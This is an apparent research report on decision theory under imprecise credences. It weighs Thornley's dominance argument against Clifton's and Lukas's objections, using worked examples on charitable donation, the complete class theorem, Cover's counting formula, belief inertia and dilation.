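Thornley conceded the point. He had believed that if an act is never uniquely best and sometimes worse than another, some lottery does at least as well on every credence in the set and better on at least one. Saving 50 lives for sure, an option in his own example, is a counterexample. It ties with the two gambles at a credence of 0.5 and is worse than one of them at every other credence, yet no lottery over the gambles improves on it. An even lottery is worth 50 on every credence in the set, and an uneven one is worth less than 50 at one end of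 the range. He now proposes asking whether reflection could lead a person to judge an act best, or tied for best, among everything she could do. He thinks the answer for his $5 donation is still no, but he accepts that this is much harder to establish.

The premise about thresholds is also doubtful. Suppose that giving *x* dollars does 2*k*√*x* units of good, where *k* ranges from 2 to 3 across the credal set, and that each dollar she keeps does one unit. The best amount to give on each member is then *k*² dollars, so every amount from $4 to $9 is uniquely best on some member. Five dollars is uniquely best where *k* is about 2.24. This result requires no special assumption about five dollars, only that each further dollar does less good than the last. It doesn't show that the donation is better than giving to another charity. That is a harder test, and comparing the donation with neighbouring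 amounts doesn't help with it.

The distinction between never being uniquely best and always being worse also determines how Thornley's rule treats abstaining. Suppose an adviser can push a donation up or down after each finding, and no plan for using the findings dominates silence. By the test from the conditional-advice argument, some weighted average of the members' lists is then all zeros. If the credal set is convex, that average is the list of one of its members. On that member, influence is worth nothing after any finding, so all plans tie. Silence is therefore best on at least one member but uniquely best on none. Thornley's rule neither permits nor forbids such options, while maximality permits them.

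### Too many dimensions

Clifton doubts that anyone can tell which options are uniquely best on some credence in the set. The policies open to a person differ in a huge number of ways, and he suspects that an argument like the one about $5 could cast doubt on any of them. Another commenter similarly complained that the test seemed to count against giving any amount to any organization.

Thornley replies that this rules out many acts but not all. If a person has finitely many options, at least one must be best on each credence in the set. Extreme acts are the easiest to defend, since someone who gives away all her money can't give more. But he admits that even this act has close alternatives, such as giving everything a millisecond earlier or later, and that it might be best on no credence in the set if we describe acts finely enough. He thinks that failing in this way is an inevitable result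 of limited minds, and easier to forgive than choosing an act that fails even under a rough description.

The proof of Pearce's lemma gives some support to this leniency. If an act falls short of the best by a tiny amount on some member, no lottery can lead it by more than that amount on every member, because the defender can pick that member. The sure life is at least 49 lives short on every member, whereas the donation that comes a millisecond late may be short by almost nothing on some member. So Clifton's objection makes it hard to find exactly optimal acts, but one can still identify a large and avoidable shortfall by showing that it is large on every member. This is hard to show when the members disagree about nearly everything.

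### Preferring a lottery to either of its results

Clifton's other objection would apply even if everyone could identify nowhere-optimal acts. Suppose the person in Thornley's case flips the coin and it lands heads. Her plan is now to save 100 lives if X is true. If she could still switch to the sure life, she would have no preference between the two, because on some credences in her set X is almost certainly false. The same would have been true on tails. So she prefers the coin flip to the sure life while knowing that the preference will disappear however the coin lands. Clifton tends to think that nobody should have to prefer a lottery over A and B to a third option C when she prefers neither A nor B to C. He finds it unfortunate that the dominance rule requires this and would welcome a repair, but he has none to offer and expects any repair to have significant drawbacks.

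The preference disappears because the coin flip was a hedge. On credences in the set that make X unlikely, the plan does badly if the coin lands heads and very well if it lands tails. Once the coin has landed heads, the possible gain from tails no longer offsets the bad result.

Thornley answers that anyone who rejects the preference must give up Dissent, Unanimity or Justification. He also offers a counterexample in which one benefit can go to either Amy or Bobby. An impartial person may have no preference about who gets it and still prefer tossing a coin to giving it to Bobby, because the toss is fairer. But this preference depends on fairness, so the example doesn't show that someone who cares only about total consequences should prefer a lottery.

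He then points out that his view has an even stranger implication. Suppose there is a fourth option, which saves nobody, and a lottery with a 97 per cent chance of that option and a 1.5 per cent chance of each gamble. The lottery's expected value is 1.5 lives saved on every credence in the set, so it dominates saving one life for certain. Yet it will probably save nobody, and the person would not prefer any of its three possible results to the sure life. Part of this strangeness also arises with precise credences, since someone who cared only about expected lives saved would give up one sure life for a 3 per cent chance of saving 50. But she would at least prefer saving 50 people to saving one.

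### Opaque sweetening

The dispute resembles an older one about people whose values, rather than credences, leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose someone can't rank a career as a lawyer, which pays more, against a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling, and an extra dollar of salary doesn't help her decide. She is offered two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Lawyer | Poet |
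| Sweetened gamble | Poet, with $1 more | Lawyer, with $1 more |

However the coin lands, she won't prefer the sweetened result to the plain one. But the sweetened gamble gives her the same chance of each career, plus a dollar either way. Philosophers call this puzzle opaque sweetening.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the sweetened gamble. They defend stochastic dominance, which requires her to prefer a gamble that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) had already defended the principle for the same kind of case. The opposing principle, statewise maximality, lets her have no preference for a gamble if she is permitted to have no preference for its outcome in any state of the world.

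One argument for statewise maximality is close to Clifton's. If a person knows that she would have no preference once she had all the facts, she may defer to her better-informed self and have no preference now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference isn't always justified. For example, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that her informed self will rank not betting below one of the bets, but sometimes she should still not bet. They conclude that the argument needs a special reason to defer when the informed self has no preference.

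They also construct a direct argument. Call a person coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if she doesn't care which prize goes with heads and which with tails. This seems plainly right for an apple and poison, where one prize is better in every way that matters to her, and likewise for an orange and poison. To get from there to the apple and the orange, they use gambles over three equally likely states:

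| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each row differs from the one above it only by swapping poison with a fruit. Under the sure-thing principle, states in which two gambles give the same prize don't matter when comparing them. So she must be indifferent between each row and the next and, if indifference is transitive, between the first and the last. But those two differ only by swapping the apple with the orange. In the same way, she must be indifferent between the plain career gamble and its reverse, and the sweetened gamble is the reverse with an extra dollar.

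Stochastic dominance alone does not settle Thornley's case. Choosing the sure life guarantees an outcome at least as good as the sure life, whereas neither gamble that the coin might select is at least as good as it, so the coin flip doesn't offer better chances in the sense that stochastic dominance requires. Another of Francis and Gustafsson's examples is closer to Thornley's case. A job comes with either $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, or an equal chance of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The lottery averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both than the sure package offers. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amount would therefore prefer the sure package, even if she couldn't rank it against either of the other two.

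If the sure package is slightly worse, say $140,000 and 25 days, the lottery is better on average in both respects. She then has the preference that Clifton finds objectionable, but it doesn't look irrational. In Thornley's case, the members of the credal set correspond to money and holidays, and the coin flip is better according to each member. Clifton could reply that money and holidays are two things a person wants, while the members are rival opinions about a single thing, but that difference doesn't explain why anyone should ignore a gain on which all the opinions agree.

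### Enlarging the credal set

In the discussion of Thornley's essay, someone suggested keeping dominance but "rectangularising" the credal set to which it applies, which means adding members until a person's expectations today match what she expects her later expectations to be. In a rectangular set, combining the odds of heads from one member with the opinions given heads from a second and the opinions given tails from a third always gives a member of the set.

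Economists developed the idea of a rectangular set for another rule, under which a person judges each option by its lowest expected value on any credence in the set. Epstein and Schneider (2003) show that her preferences stay consistent over time if and only if the set is rectangular and she updates each credence separately. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the members of the set as experts and add more until they have the smallest rectangular set containing the original group.

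Thornley's coin shows the effect on maximality. Combining a credence in X of 0.005 given heads with one of 0.995 given tails adds a new member to the set. On that member, the coin almost certainly selects the losing gamble, so the flip is worth only half a life. The flip therefore no longer dominates the sure life, so Clifton's problem disappears.

Suppose that the set is rectangular and that, after each piece of information, the planned act is no better than an alternative on some credence in the set. Those credences can be pasted together into a single member of the set, on which the whole plan is no better than the plan of taking the alternatives. So if every step of a plan will seem optional when it comes, the plan seems optional from the start.

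However, some of the new members are implausible. No amount of reflection would convince anyone that how an ordinary fair coin lands indicates whether X is true. Thornley says such functions don't belong in a set meant to contain the opinions a person could reach by reflecting on her evidence. They also fail the stricter standard for membership, since adopting one of them would be less reasonable than adopting an original member. A person who used the larger set couldn't even be indifferent about which gamble to assign to heads and which to tails, because on the new member one assignment is worth half a life and the reverse is worth 99.5 lives.

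A defender can say that the added functions represent only how the agent chooses, not what she believes. This avoids attributing absurd opinions to her, but it abandons Unanimity for her actual opinions, since she may now reject a plan that does better on every one of them. The commenter who made the suggestion worried less about this than about creating too much imprecision.

### Plans whose steps will all seem optional

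Lukas's case of the friend's $1,000 donation has the same structure, with the finding in place of the coin. If the adviser tossed a fair coin between "good" and "bad", her plan would be worth the same as silence on both credences in the set. The finding works like a coin slightly biased towards the better answer, so following it gains 100 on both credences. But after a positive finding she won't prefer "good" to silence, and after a negative one she won't prefer "bad" to silence.

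If Thornley is right, this doesn't excuse silence, because the plans are compared before she looks, and all her opinions favour following the finding. If Clifton is right, and the point about lotteries extends to findings, she needn't prefer a plan if she will later regard each of its steps as optional. She may then say nothing all her life, as long as each silence is permissible at the time.

Rectangularising has the same result. The enlarged set contains a member that combines values from two original members: a dollar is worth −9.9 after a positive finding, as on one, and 9.9 after a negative finding, as on the other. On this new member, following the finding does 9,900 worse than silence. The enlargement turns imprecision about the balance into imprecision about direction, because a positive finding is slightly good news on every original member but overwhelmingly bad news on the new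 one.

Clifton's objection is in tension with his and DiGiovanni's advice to discard dominated plans. He could adopt a weaker rule that discards only plans that are certain to do worse than some alternative. That rule would still forbid refusing both of Elga's bets, but it would permit an adviser to stay silent, because any finding can mislead, and an adviser who followed a misleading finding would do worse than one who stayed silent.

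This fallback position is harder to defend when the choice comes up many times. Suppose she advises on 1,000 separate projects, each of which does one unit of good or one unit of harm per dollar. For each project she can add or remove one dollar, and she gets a signal that has a 60 per cent chance of being right on every member of her set, independently of the other signals. She gains one unit each time she follows a correct signal and loses one each time she follows a wrong one, so following them all has an expected gain of 200 units over silence. On every member, the chance that she does no better than by staying silent is less than one in a hundred million. Yet if her credences about each project run from 0 to 1, silence will seem optional every time. Judging each step separately would therefore let her pass up an almost certain gain. In a rectangular set, her silence could be justified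 only on members for which the signals are reliably wrong.

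## Whether a policy must fit some reasonable credence, and how many policies do

Lukas had another argument against abstaining, which doesn't depend on a friend asking for advice. He considered the whole life of someone, such as Ben, who is clueless about the long run and works on animal welfare, cares for friends and family, or writes in defence of cluelessness. Ben's plan covers everything he might learn, and parts of it look strange. He may change his work completely if he learns how shrimp die on farms, but he changes nothing if he learns something that seems highly relevant to the next million years. Lukas doubted that exactly this plan would be best under any reasonable set of precise beliefs.

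He argued that if a plan never exposes a person to a sure loss, it has the highest expected value on some probability function *P*. This *P* ought to lie within the person's credal set. But a *P* on which Ben's plan has the highest expected value seems too contorted to belong in a reasonable credal set. He concluded that Ben's plan either exposes Ben to a sure loss or fits no opinion that Ben could reasonably hold.

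Lukas tentatively held that *P* ought to lie in the credal set, but he didn't know whether this followed from the rule against dominated plans or had to be added to it. This requirement is in effect E-admissibility applied to plans, since it permits a plan only if some member of the set ranks it at least as high as every alternative. He also conceded that real people can't avoid every sure loss, because some of their beliefs contradict each other. He wanted a milder test that rules out only the waste people can avoid.

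### The complete class theorem

The claim that *P* exists relies on a result from statistics. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure there is one that does at least as well whatever the truth is and that is optimal on some prior, which is a probability function held before the data arrive. In the LessWrong essay *Complete Class*, abramdemski (2018) gives a simple version for finitely many possible worlds and acts. A plan is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Every admissible plan then has the highest expected value on some probability function over the worlds.

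Elga's two bets on the weather illustrate this with two worlds, rain and no rain. The best plan is to take only the bet against rain if the credence in rain is below 0.4, both bets if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and only the bet on rain if it is above 0.6. Refusing both bets is not best at any credence, and it is the only plan that is sure to do worse than another.

The theorem holds only if lotteries between options are allowed. Without them, saving one life for certain in Thornley's case would be admissible, because each gamble saves nobody in one of the two worlds, even though no credence makes saving one life the best option. A coin flip between the gambles rules that option out, because it saves an expected 50 lives in each world.

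The theorem holds for a geometric reason. Each plan can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its values in the different worlds, and lotteries over plans fill in the space between the points to form a convex shape. If a plan is admissible, no point in the shape is better than the plan in every world, so a flat surface through the plan's point can separate the shape from the region of better points. The slope of that surface gives a rate of exchange between value in one world and value in another. In Elga's case, switching from both bets to the bet on rain alone gains $10 if it rains and loses $15 if it doesn't, so a person with a credence of 0.6 in rain is indifferent to the switch. Such rates, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities in *P*. The reasoning is the same as in Pearce's lemma, with worlds in place of members of the credal set.

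The theorem doesn't guarantee that *P* is sensible. In the discussion of abramdemski's essay, a commenter imagined someone who always gives a coin no chance of landing heads and pays a penalty equal to the square of her error. Her forecast is admissible, since no other forecast does better if the coin always lands tails. But it is the best forecast only if *P* gives tails a probability of 1. A person can avoid sure losses and still act as if she held an absurd opinion, so Lukas needs the credal set to exclude such opinions.

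### Whether *P* has to be a belief

Clifton and DiGiovanni deny that *P* has to be something a person believes. They say theorems like this one show that her behaviour must look as if she had some prior, but that prior may be unrelated to the beliefs she endorses. Their defender in the LessWrong thread made the same point about Lukas's argument. *P* is a mathematical device that describes the structure of her behaviour, while her credal set contains the functions that would be no less reasonable than each other as beliefs. The theorem does not show that *P* belongs to that set.

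The same commenter on abramdemski's essay drew a parallel with bargaining. Suppose two people settle a dispute by choosing the outcome with the largest product of their gains, a rule that John Nash proposed. For some pair of weights, their settlement also maximizes the weighted sum of their gains. But they didn't use those weights to reach it, and finding the weights requires working out the settlement first. abramdemski largely accepted the criticism, which applies equally to priors.

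Some philosophers would reject the distinction between *P* and a person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a person's credences simply are whatever function represents her choices as maximizing expected value. On that view, Ben believes *P* whatever he says, so he has a precise credence in everything, and the view rules out imprecise credences by definition. The encyclopedia favors a broader account, on which a belief is whatever guides assertion and reasoning as well as choice. Ben says he has no idea how his work affects the distant future, and he reasons accordingly. His carrying on working doesn't show that he secretly thinks the effects cancel out.

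Lukas's requirement is more plausible if Ben has precise credences but can't tell what they are. His credal set would then be a list of candidates, one of which is correct, and if he chose well by his own standards, his plan would be optimal on that one. Isaac Levi distinguished this kind of ignorance about one's own mind from having no precise credence, and most arguments for cluelessness concern the latter.

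### Betting at odds that nobody thinks right

Lukas replied that Ben should allow some chance, however small, that somebody will ask him to bet on any given question. If he wants to avoid a dominated plan, he has to settle in advance what odds he would give after any evidence. Those odds have to be *P*'s odds, or his plan as a whole wouldn't maximize expected value on *P*. And, Lukas said, maximality permits him to bet only at odds inside his credal set, so *P* must be in that set.

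To make the argument precise, suppose that Ben names a number *q* for some claim and pays a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and *q*² if it is false. If his credence is *p*, his expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

He does best by naming *p*, and does worse the further he moves from it. Lukas admitted that it would be hard to convince Ben he was really betting on the far future, because some of those bets would be difficult to settle even afterwards. But Lukas needed only a small chance that Ben was really betting on it, and he thought choices that depend indirectly on a question would help in the same way.

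The defender found the mistake in the last step. Suppose the reasonable credences in a claim run from 0.2 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.7. On a credence of 0.49, only numbers between 0.48 and 0.5 do better than 0.5, and on a credence of 0.51, only numbers between 0.5 and 0.52 do. No number is in both ranges, so no single number dominates 0.5. A lottery over several numbers doesn't dominate it either, since the spread only adds to the expected penalty. Maximality therefore permits Ben to name 0.5, although it is not a reasonable credence. Maximality forbids 0.75, because 0.7 is closer to every credence in the set. He may name any number from the lowest reasonable credence to the highest, including those between 0.49 and 0.51.

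But on each reasonable credence, that credence is itself a better number than 0.5. So E-admissibility forbids 0.5, and the argument from bets works only for someone who already accepts a requirement like E-admissibility or whose credal set has no gaps.

It is hard to think of evidence that would make 0.49 and 0.51 reasonable but not 0.5. Other gaps are easier to understand. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two members agree that two claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. One member gives each claim a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their average gives each claim 1/2, but it gives the two together 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires.

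Suppose the first claim is that bed nets increase the population and the second is that a larger population makes extinction more likely. On the average function, learning the first claim raises the probability of the second from 1/2 to 5/9. On both members, the claims are independent, so learning the first does not change the probability of the second. A person who is sure that the claims are independent therefore has a reason to leave the average out of her credal set, though Levi argued that credal sets should include all such averages.

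### Averages that every member rejects

Adding a credal set's averages to the set never changes which plans maximality rules out, because a plan that does better on every member also does better on every average of them. Avoiding dominance therefore guarantees at most a *P* somewhere in the convex hull, which is the set together with all its averages, and only if no lottery over plans dominates the person's plan.

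This matters for Ben because a *P* on which long-run effects cancel can come from members who all deny that they do. Suppose he has two members, each of which gives the same probability to any news he might receive:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate value of a shrimp project | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Long-run value of the project | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Change in value after a study of slaughter methods | −15 | −15 | −15 |
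| Change in value after a finding about the far future | 300 | −300 | 0 |

On the even average, the project is worth 10. The study lowers its value to −5, so Ben should drop it in that case. The finding about the far future leaves its value at 10, so in that case he should carry on. Lukas thought this pattern would need contorted beliefs, but nobody had to invent a strange theory to get it. Each member would still find the average odd, because each thinks that the project's long-run effects are a hundred times as large as its immediate ones. The defender compared acting on such a *P* to betting at 0.5 in the example with the gap.

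The defender also claimed that the hull contains functions on which the long-run value is vanishingly small given any evidence too weak to resolve a person's cluelessness. Whether that is true depends on what counts as small. In the case of the friend's $1,000 donation, the finding leaves the adviser as clueless as before, but on every average of her two members a dollar is worth 0.2 more after a positive finding than after a negative one, so no average makes it worth nothing after both. The even average comes closest, with values of 0.1 and −0.1, and on that average she gains 100 by following the finding. She should follow it if that takes only a word to a friend, but not if it takes a week away from work that does more than 100 units of immediate good.

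Sometimes Ben doesn't need an average. If his credences range continuously from members on which a project harms the long run to members on which it helps, the long-run effect is exactly zero on some member in between, which is enough to defend a single act. To defend a plan of ignoring free opportunities in both directions, he needs one member on which influence is worth nothing after every finding. This is harder because a member that gives zero after one finding may give a large value after the next. In this respect, Lukas was right that plans are harder to defend than acts.

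If a credal set is convex, any *P* in its hull is already a member, and Lukas has no objection to a plan that is optimal on it. If the set has gaps, *P* may fall into one, and Ben then has to admit that no opinion he considers reasonable recommends his plan above all others. That is awkward, but Thornley's argument against such options doesn't apply here, because it relied on a lottery that does better on every member, and there may be no such lottery when the set has gaps. Forbidding Ben's plan would then take a different reason for requiring plans to be somewhere-optimal, and Lukas offered only that the requirement is intuitively compelling.

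### Comparing the two sets by size

Lukas suggested another approach, which is to compare the "size" of the set of reasonable credences with the "size" of the set of possible policies. If there are vastly more credences, perhaps each policy fits some reasonable credence. If there aren't, requiring a policy to fit a reasonable credence will probably rule out many policies.

Counting the credences and the plans doesn't show whether every plan is optimal on some credence. There are infinitely many credences between 0.3 and 0.7, and a person with finitely many findings and acts has only finitely many plans, but most of those plans may not be optimal on any credence. The example below and the counts based on it are original to this report, except for a formula from the engineer Thomas Cover.

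An evaluator gives a project a score from 1 to 10. The project is either good, in which case funding it does one unit of good, or bad, in which case funding it does one unit of harm. For every member of the credal set, a good project gets a score of *i* with probability *i*/55, and a bad project gets it with probability (11 − *i*)/55. A score of 10 is ten times as likely for a good project as for a bad one, a score of 6 is 1.2 times as likely, and a score of 1 is a tenth as likely. The donor can plan to fund or not fund the project at each of the ten scores, so she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans.

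If her credence before seeing the score is *c* that the project is good, the possibility of a score of *i* adds

[*c* · *i* − (1 − *c*)(11 − *i*)] / 55

to the value of a plan that funds on that score. This is positive exactly when *i* is greater than 11(1 − *c*). So every credence recommends a minimum score:

| Credence that the project is good | Best plan |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never fund |
| 0.3 | Fund at 8 or more |
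| 0.5 | Fund at 6 or more |
| 0.7 | Fund at 4 or more |
| 0.95 | Always fund |

The minimum score for funding can be anything from 1 to 10, or she can never fund, which makes 11 plans. Each is uniquely optimal on some credence. The other 1,013 plans are not optimal on any credence, and if she can use lotteries, maximality forbids all of them however widely her credences range. For example, if she funded only on odd scores, she would fund a good project with probability 25/55 and a bad one with probability 30/55. If she funded at 6 or more, the probabilities would be 40/55 and 15/55, which is better whether the project is good or bad.

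Infinitely many credences can still support only a few plans, because nearby credences support the same plan. For example, everyone with a credence between 5/11 and 6/11 should fund at 6 or more. If the reasonable credences run from 0.3 to 0.7, they support only five plans in total.

Two of the 11 optimal plans, "never fund" and "always fund", ignore the evidence, so the small number of optimal plans doesn't show that ignoring it is forbidden. "Never fund" requires a credence below 1/11, and "always fund" requires one above 10/11. If the credences range from 0.3 to 0.7, funding at 8 or more is better than never funding for every credence in that range.

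Abstaining does worse if the donor can either increase or reduce a gift. Suppose the project already has a gift, and after each score she can add a dollar, take one away or leave it alone, at no cost to herself. She has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans. Again only 11 are uniquely optimal on some credence, and in all of them she adds a dollar above some score and takes one away below it. Leaving the gift alone after every score is not even tied for best on any credence, because no credence makes more than one score neutral.

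The gap between the two sets widens if the donor makes more decisions. Suppose a second evaluator independently scores the same project by the same rules, and the donor decides about one dollar after the first score and another after the second. She could face 110 situations, 10 with one score and 100 with two, so she has 2¹¹⁰ plans, or about 1.3 × 10³³. Each situation has a single credence at which she would be indifferent, and these divide the range of credences into at most 111 parts. At most 111 plans are therefore uniquely optimal at some credence.

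### The count with more hypotheses

A donor who distinguishes only good projects from bad ones has a single credence to vary. With more hypotheses, she has more ways to adjust her opinion to fit a plan. Let there be *d* hypotheses and *n* findings, let all members agree on how likely each finding is under each hypothesis, and let there again be two acts. The number of plans that are uniquely optimal on some prior is then at most

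2 · [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *d* − 1)],

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

Cover published this formula in 1965 in a study of simple pattern-recognizing machines, which sort their inputs by a weighted sum of features. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit it to Ludwig Schläfli, who proved in the nineteenth century that it counts the regions into which *n* flat surfaces through a single point divide a space of *d* dimensions. The count is exact when the surfaces are in general position, meaning that any *d* of the directions at right angles to them are linearly independent. Otherwise there are fewer regions.

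To apply this to plans, we can treat a member's probabilities for the *d* hypotheses as a point in *d*-dimensional space. For each finding, the points where the two acts are equally good form a surface. On one side of it the donor should fund after that finding, and on the other side she shouldn't. Two members on the same side of every surface recommend the same plan, so there can't be more uniquely optimal plans than there are regions into which the surfaces divide the space.

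Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one item at a time. In terms of plans, a new finding adds one more surface, which cuts some of the existing regions in two and leaves the rest whole. The number it cuts is the number of pieces into which the old surfaces divide the new one, and the new surface has one dimension fewer. If R(*n*, *d*) is the number of regions, then

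R(*n* + 1, *d*) = R(*n*, *d*) + R(*n*, *d* − 1).

A single surface always makes two regions, and repeating the step from there produces the formula.

| Hypotheses | Findings | All plans | Most that can be uniquely optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 7.9 million |
| 50 | 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 6.3 × 10²⁹ |

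In the example with the scores, the formula gives 20 but the true number is 11, because the formula also counts regions where some of the weights are negative and so can't be probabilities. The figures in the last column are upper limits for the same reason.

With five hypotheses and 100 findings, at most about one plan in 1.6 × 10²³ is uniquely optimal on some prior. But this limit weakens quickly as the number of hypotheses grows. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that when there are twice as many items as weights, a linear threshold unit can produce exactly half of the possible ways to sort the items. Likewise, at most half of plans are uniquely optimal on some prior when there are two findings per hypothesis, and the formula excludes no plans once there are as many hypotheses as findings.

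Lukas is partly right to compare sizes, but the comparison should be between the number of independent ways in which reasonable opinions can differ and the number of findings a plan has to cover. Nobody knows the first number for opinions about the far future. It can be far larger for someone who gives every detailed history of the next million years its own probability than for someone who thinks in terms of five broad scenarios.

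### When members disagree about what findings mean

All of these limits assume that the members agree on what each finding means. Without that agreement, even the donor who funds on odd scores can fit her policy to a prior on which the evaluator tends to give good projects odd scores and bad projects even ones.

The complete class theorem allows this kind of freedom. abramdemski wanted to derive probabilities from the theorem without assuming any at the start, including the probability that an instrument gives a wrong reading, so he made the reading part of the world. In one world the temperature is zero degrees and the thermometer shows zero, and in another the temperature is zero and the thermometer shows one. Treating the evaluator's scores the same way gives 20 worlds, one for each combination of a score and a kind of project. Each score is compatible with two worlds, and a prior can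 divide probability between those two in any way without affecting what it implies about the other scores. It can therefore make funding look good after any scores we choose and bad after the rest, so each of the 1,024 plans is uniquely optimal on some prior.

Abstaining is also optimal on some prior. One prior gives a good project and a bad project equal probability after every score. On that prior, adding a dollar to the gift or taking one away has zero expected value, so leaving the gift alone is tied for best, and it is uniquely best if changing the gift takes any effort. If a prior may relate scores to project quality in any way, requiring a plan to be optimal on some *P* excludes nothing, and which plans are excluded depends entirely on which functions are reasonable.

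The members of a reasonable credal set can disagree about what evidence means, but only within limits. Suppose each member starts from the agreed strength of each score, such as ten to one in favour of a good project for a score of 10, and may multiply or divide it by up to *k*, separately for each score. A member can then treat scores of 5 and 6 as neutral if *k* is only 1.2, but can treat all ten scores as neutral only if *k* is at least 10. So a person may be able to justify ignoring weak evidence if the members disagree slightly, but justifying ignoring strong evidence requires much more disagreement.

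Ben's plan requires his members to agree about what a study of slaughter methods shows, at least about the immediate effects, but to disagree so much about findings on the far future that some member, or some average of members, treats those findings as neutral. This pattern isn't obviously contrived, because people can examine a shrimp but have never observed how any project affects the next million years. DiGiovanni's argument about effects that nobody has thought of is a reason to expect this kind of disagreement. But the neutrality has to hold for everything Ben might learn about the far future and could easily act on, including findings much stronger than any he has now.

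Lukas's other example is harder to fit to any *P*. He imagined that a clueless person might change her life after reading a new argument about how to make decisions under cluelessness. Someone who maximizes expected value on a fixed *P* never changes her decision rule, so she would make the same change only if the argument were evidence, according to *P*, about which work does more good, which it may not be. The clueless person's change of mind could still be sensible, since real people haven't thought through every argument in advance, and Lukas's milder test would have to allow for that.

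The counting model also leaves out much of what makes Ben's case difficult. In the model, findings arrive whether or not anyone looks for them, and looking takes no time away from other work. Every project has the same stakes and no side effects. Ben, by contrast, can choose whether to read a report about the far future, and the time he spends on it has consequences that his members may disagree about.

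## Plans that act in order to learn

People often have to act before they can find anything out. Someone who plans to explore and then adapt will try a project whose consequences she doesn't know, watch what happens, and then continue or stop. If she does this in order to influence the far future, her plan is influence-seeking. If the plan also does better than abstaining on every member of her credal set, maximality forbids her to abstain.

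Exploring might narrow a wide credal set by bringing its members closer together, but evidence sometimes leaves the set as wide as it was or makes it wider.

### Evidence that doesn't narrow the set

Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and then sees it land heads 500 times and tails 500 times. She ought to be confident that it is close to fair. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* shows that she won't be if her credal set is wide enough. Every function in the set moves towards one half, but some hardly move. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

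The beta distributions, a convenient family of priors, make it easy to see how this happens. Each prior works as if the person had already seen α heads and β tails. Her credence in heads is α/(α + β) before the tosses and (α + *h*)/(α + β + *n*) after *h* heads in *n* tosses.

| Imagined heads | Imagined tails | Credence in heads at the start | Credence after 500 heads and 500 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
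| 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.503 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.797 |

Excluding extreme opinions at the start doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every prior's starting credence in heads must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that some permitted prior will end up at any given number in that range, whatever the tosses show. For example, a prior with 5,100 imagined heads and 900 imagined tails starts at 0.85 and, after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, ends at 5,600/7,000 = 0.8. Limiting the number of imagined tosses in each prior works better. If the limit is ten, all the credences end up between 0.495 and 0.505.

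James Joyce accepts inertia in the coin case. He thinks that someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias also has no settled view about how the tosses should change her mind. Vallinder answers that inertia extends far beyond coins. If a credal set must contain every function compatible with the evidence, then a person's credence in almost any claim that her evidence doesn't strictly prove or disprove will range from 0 to 1 and stay that way. The stricter standard for membership can avoid this by excluding stubborn priors as less reasonable than the rest. But anyone who relies on it still has to show that the priors that meet it don't also produce widespread inertia.

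Another remedy is to change how a person updates her set on evidence. She could drop every function that gave her observations a probability below some threshold. That would remove the prior with 5,100 imagined heads, on which an even split was almost impossible. But the order in which she receives evidence may then affect her final credences, and the threshold may eliminate every function she has. Sarah Moss argues that norms for imprecise credences should apply to the whole set rather than to each member, which allows updates that conditionalizing each member would never produce.

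Seamus Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) argues that inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. Xu's *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* (2025) argues that where inertia does occur, a person's opinions could depend on whether she thought of a new possibility before or after she received her evidence. That would be a further difficulty for a clueless altruist, who expects to keep thinking of new possibilities.

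### Evidence that widens the set

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't be bad in expectation for someone with precise credences, because it lets her choose the best act for each case instead of one act for all of them. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give an example with two urns, one full of black marbles and the other full of white ones. A fair coin decides which urn a marble comes from, and a bet on black wins £3 or loses £1. Betting without knowing the urn has an expected value of £1. If she can first learn which urn it is, she will bet only if it is the black one, which raises the expected value to £1.50.

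Now suppose she knows only that the two urns hold ten marbles each, and that ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white. Every member of her set of credences gives black a probability of exactly one half, because any surplus of black in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. The bet is still worth £1. But once she learns which urn the marble comes from, whichever urn it is, her credence in black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet is worth anything from −£1 to £3. This is called dilation.

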